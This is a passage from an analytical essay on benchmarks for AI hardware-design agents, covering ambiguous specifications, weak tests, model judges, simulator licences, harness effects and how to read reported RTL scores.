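If a task description doesn't specify the type of reset, a circuit with a synchronous reset and one with an asynchronous reset both satisfy it. But if the test raises `rst` between two clock edges and checks `q` immediately, the synchronous circuit fails. Wang and colleagues found tasks that never specify the reset type, so models had to guess. Other tests expect a register to start at zero, although the description doesn't mention a starting value.

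Latency can also make a benchmark's tests unreliable. A test that accepts a result in any cycle misses timing errors, while one that requires a particular cycle rejects a slower pipelined design even if the specification sets no limit. The test writer can't solve this alone, because the specification has to define when the result is due.

Wang and colleagues checked that each module's specification in RTL-BenchLS describes only one possible behaviour. The specification of a serial receiver, for example, gives the reset type, the bit order and the exact number of clock cycles per bit. This makes the grading fair, but it makes the task easier than real work, where engineers also have to notice when a specification leaves something out.

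### Tests that accept wrong designs

Weak tests raise scores by accepting incorrect code. Pinckney and colleagues ran each of CVDP's hidden tests on the reference solution and on the unfinished starting code, and removed 78 of 1,313 problems because of the results. This check catches only the worst tests, since a test that rejects unfinished code may still accept a module with a subtle bug.

The best measure of how much weak tests can inflate scores is the gap in NotSoTiny between code that passes the projects' own tests and code that is provably correct. The gap is probably smaller elsewhere, because NotSoTiny's hobby projects had unusually thin tests.

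A better check is to put deliberate bugs, called mutants, into the reference designs and see whether the tests catch them. Wang and colleagues did this for RTL-BenchLS and confirmed that their tests or formal scripts detected the bugs. Few of the other benchmarks for writing or repairing circuits report a similar check, so it is hard to say how many faulty designs pass them. Ambiguous tasks also lower scores while weak tests raise them, so nobody can correct a published score by adding or subtracting a few points.

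### AI models as judges

Language models also help build benchmarks and grade answers. The model that filtered CVDP's problems also judged whether each description matched the reference solution and the test. Pinckney and colleagues don't report how often engineers would have agreed with its ratings.

They also used OpenAI's o1 to explain why models failed, and some of its explanations are implausible. For example, o1 put 90% of Llama 3.1 405B's failures at completing modules into a group labelled "Arbiter meltdown;Metastability hazards". Metastability is a physical effect in which a register's output is briefly neither 0 nor 1. Ordinary simulation of Verilog code doesn't reproduce it, so it is very unlikely to have caused the failures.

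RTL-BenchLS has a better reason for using a judge, because some of its tasks ask for changes that improve the code without affecting its behaviour, and comparing the answer with the developers' patch can reject a good alternative. Wang and colleagues therefore had a model list requirements and a strong model, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, check each patch against them. Specific requirements are easier to verify than a general impression of quality. However, two of the models under test come from OpenAI, as GPT-6.1 Sol does, so it would help to know how often the judge agrees with engineers.

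### Licences and missing problems

Many hardware tests are harder to rerun than Python benchmarks because they need commercial simulators. CVDP's testbench and assertion problems, 187 in the single-answer set and 66 in the agent set, make up about a third of the benchmark and run on Cadence's Xcelium. In HWE-Bench, the 245 OpenTitan tasks need Synopsys's VCS, and the other 172 run on the free simulator Verilator.

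A licence doesn't solve everything, since the 29 OpenTitan tasks that Du and colleagues couldn't run failed even with VCS.

Leaving out the commercial part can change the conclusions as well as the sample size. These are April 2026 scores from HWE-Bench, calculated from the counts that Cui and colleagues published:

| System | OpenTitan (needs VCS) | The other five projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 64% | 80% |
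| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 64% | 74% |
| GLM 5.1 in OpenHands | 62% | 65% |

A researcher with only free tools would find GLM 5.1 about 16 points behind GPT-5.4. On OpenTitan, the gap is 2 points.

Models did worst on the CVDP problems that need Xcelium. Researchers without an Xcelium licence skip these problems, so later papers tend to report higher averages and cover verification less.

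The name CVDP alone doesn't identify which problems a paper used, even among papers that use only free tools. Eryilmaz used 302 problems and compared the results with other systems on 262 of them. Zhao's work on the Arch language covered 287, and VeriPilot used only the 35 that involve fixing bugs. The full categories have also changed size. The five categories in Eryilmaz's subset had 305 problems in the original CVDP paper and 302 in version 1.0.2, though a difference of three hardly affects an average.

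### Model or harness?

Because most agent scores cover the harness too, a difference between two rows of a table can come from either part. Eryilmaz reproduces CVDP scores from Nvidia's work on the ACE-RTL agent that make this easy to see, because three of the systems use Claude 4:

| System | Complete a module | Write from a specification | Modify a module | Fix a bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, single attempts | 44% | 49% | 51% | 54% |
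| MAGE with Claude 4 | 47% | 55% | 71% | 63% |
| ACE-RTL with Claude 4 | 81% | 90% | 82% | 89% |

ACE-RTL scores up to 40 points higher than the model alone. Much of this may come from repeated attempts, since the full system can make up to 150 at each problem. Smaller models benefit too. The small Qwen model that solved 36.5% of VerilogEval in single attempts reached 75.0% inside the ChipCraftX system with the same weights.

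In HWE-Bench, Cui and colleagues ran most models in their developers' own harnesses and warn that the scores are for whole systems. They ran Qwen3.6 Plus in OpenHands because it did noticeably worse in Qwen's own harness during a pilot run. That was fair to Qwen, but the other models may not have been in their best harness. Reasoning effort also differed, with GPT-5.4 set to "xhigh" and the Claude models to "high". GPT-5.4 solved only 11 more of the 417 tasks than Claude Opus 4.6, too few to show which model is better.

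Du and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash, run in OpenHands, resolved 30 more tasks than the larger V4 Pro, run in Claude Code. The difference in harness is at least as likely to explain this gap as Flash being better at the work.

Researchers can separate the effects of the model and the harness by running every model in every harness. Phoenix-bench did some of this, and GPT-5.2's score varied more than fivefold between harnesses. A full grid is expensive, but even running two models in two harnesses would help. Harness scores are still useful to a company that plans to buy the complete product.

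### Repairs under way

Version 1.1.0 of CVDP, released on June 8, 2026, uses stable versions of the free tools cocotb, Yosys and Icarus Verilog, according to Si2, a non-profit that develops standards for chip-design software. The tools affect the grades. In the ChipCraftX system's best run on VerilogEval, one of the two failures was a circuit that Icarus Verilog rejected in its strict mode for an older version of the language. Eryilmaz suspects that the other failure depends on how a particular simulator handles timing.

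The new version also includes a ready-made setup for Claude Code, so researchers no longer have to build their own harness. The newer cocotb should make it easier to support other simulators, but the Xcelium problems may not yet run on free ones.

There are also 100 new problems from more than 40 open-source repositories, with larger designs and bugs that people inserted by hand. They should be more realistic than the original problems, which engineers wrote from scratch. However, models may have seen the correct versions of these designs in training.

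Si2 has also adopted CVDP for a public leaderboard, LBC-bench. Berke (2026) explains in *Introducing the LBC-bench Leaderboard* that visitors can filter the results by problem type and data set release. Badges mark open-source submissions and independently verified results. The software is public, so other teams can run the same evaluation. Berke's post, dated July 21, describes the system but gives no scores.

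This addresses several of the problems above, especially the confusion over subsets and versions. The verification badge is probably the most valuable part, because most hardware scores come from the people who built the system. Checking the testbench categories will still require a Cadence licence as long as they depend on Xcelium. The badge also doesn't guarantee that the tests are good, because a rerun repeats any mistakes in them.

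### What open-source designs can say about industry

Some open-source hardware is close to industrial work. OpenTitan, for example, is a large project with a professional UVM test environment. RTL-BenchLS includes modules from NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source AI accelerator, and from the XuanTie C910 processor. An agent that can't follow signals through these projects will probably have trouble with a company's private ones.

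These designs also cast some doubt on ChipBench's claim that industrial modules typically exceed 10,000 lines. The 404 NVDLA modules in RTL-BenchLS average 41 lines, and the longest has 479. Wang and colleagues selected self-contained modules and screened them by size, so the real average is surely higher. But short modules clearly occur in industrial designs, and the difficulty may lie more in how modules fit together than in their length.

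Success on open-source projects is weaker evidence than failure, because models may have read the code, its documentation and years of discussion about it. A private design may use buses, scripts and naming rules that appear nowhere on the internet. Benchmarks also remove some of the work. In CVDP, the model gets only the files it needs, whereas an engineer has to find them first. Pinckney and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks don't cover a project from start to manufacture, and that companies may have their own tools and requirements.

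Some work from 2026 went beyond open-source designs, including OpenAI's work on its own chips and AMD's, and the UVMarvel tests on industrial subsystems. Neither shows how often an agent would succeed at an ordinary task in a private project. Eryilmaz says that public benchmark results can't establish how well the ChipCraftX system would do on proprietary designs, and plans to test it on them.

A chip company could run a good test without publishing any code. For each bug its engineers fixed in the past year, it would give an agent the original report and the design from before the fix, then run the company's own tests on the agent's patch. The fixes wouldn't be in any public training data. The company could publish the success rate, the types of bug and the time engineers spent reviewing the patches. Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment, but an independent evaluator working inside the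 company could check it.

### Reading a hardware score

Five questions catch most of the problems described here:

- Which model was it, and when? The best HWE-Bench score rose by 28 points between April and November 2026, partly because the test changed.
- Which problems did it attempt? "CVDP" can mean 783 problems or 35.
- What tools and help did it have? Look for the harness, the number of attempts, the time limit and any hints that the developers wrote after seeing the benchmark.
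- Who wrote the tests, and could the system see their results before it gave its final answer?
- At what stage did the grading happen? Code that compiles can fail in simulation, and a circuit that meets its timing after synthesis can miss it after place and route.
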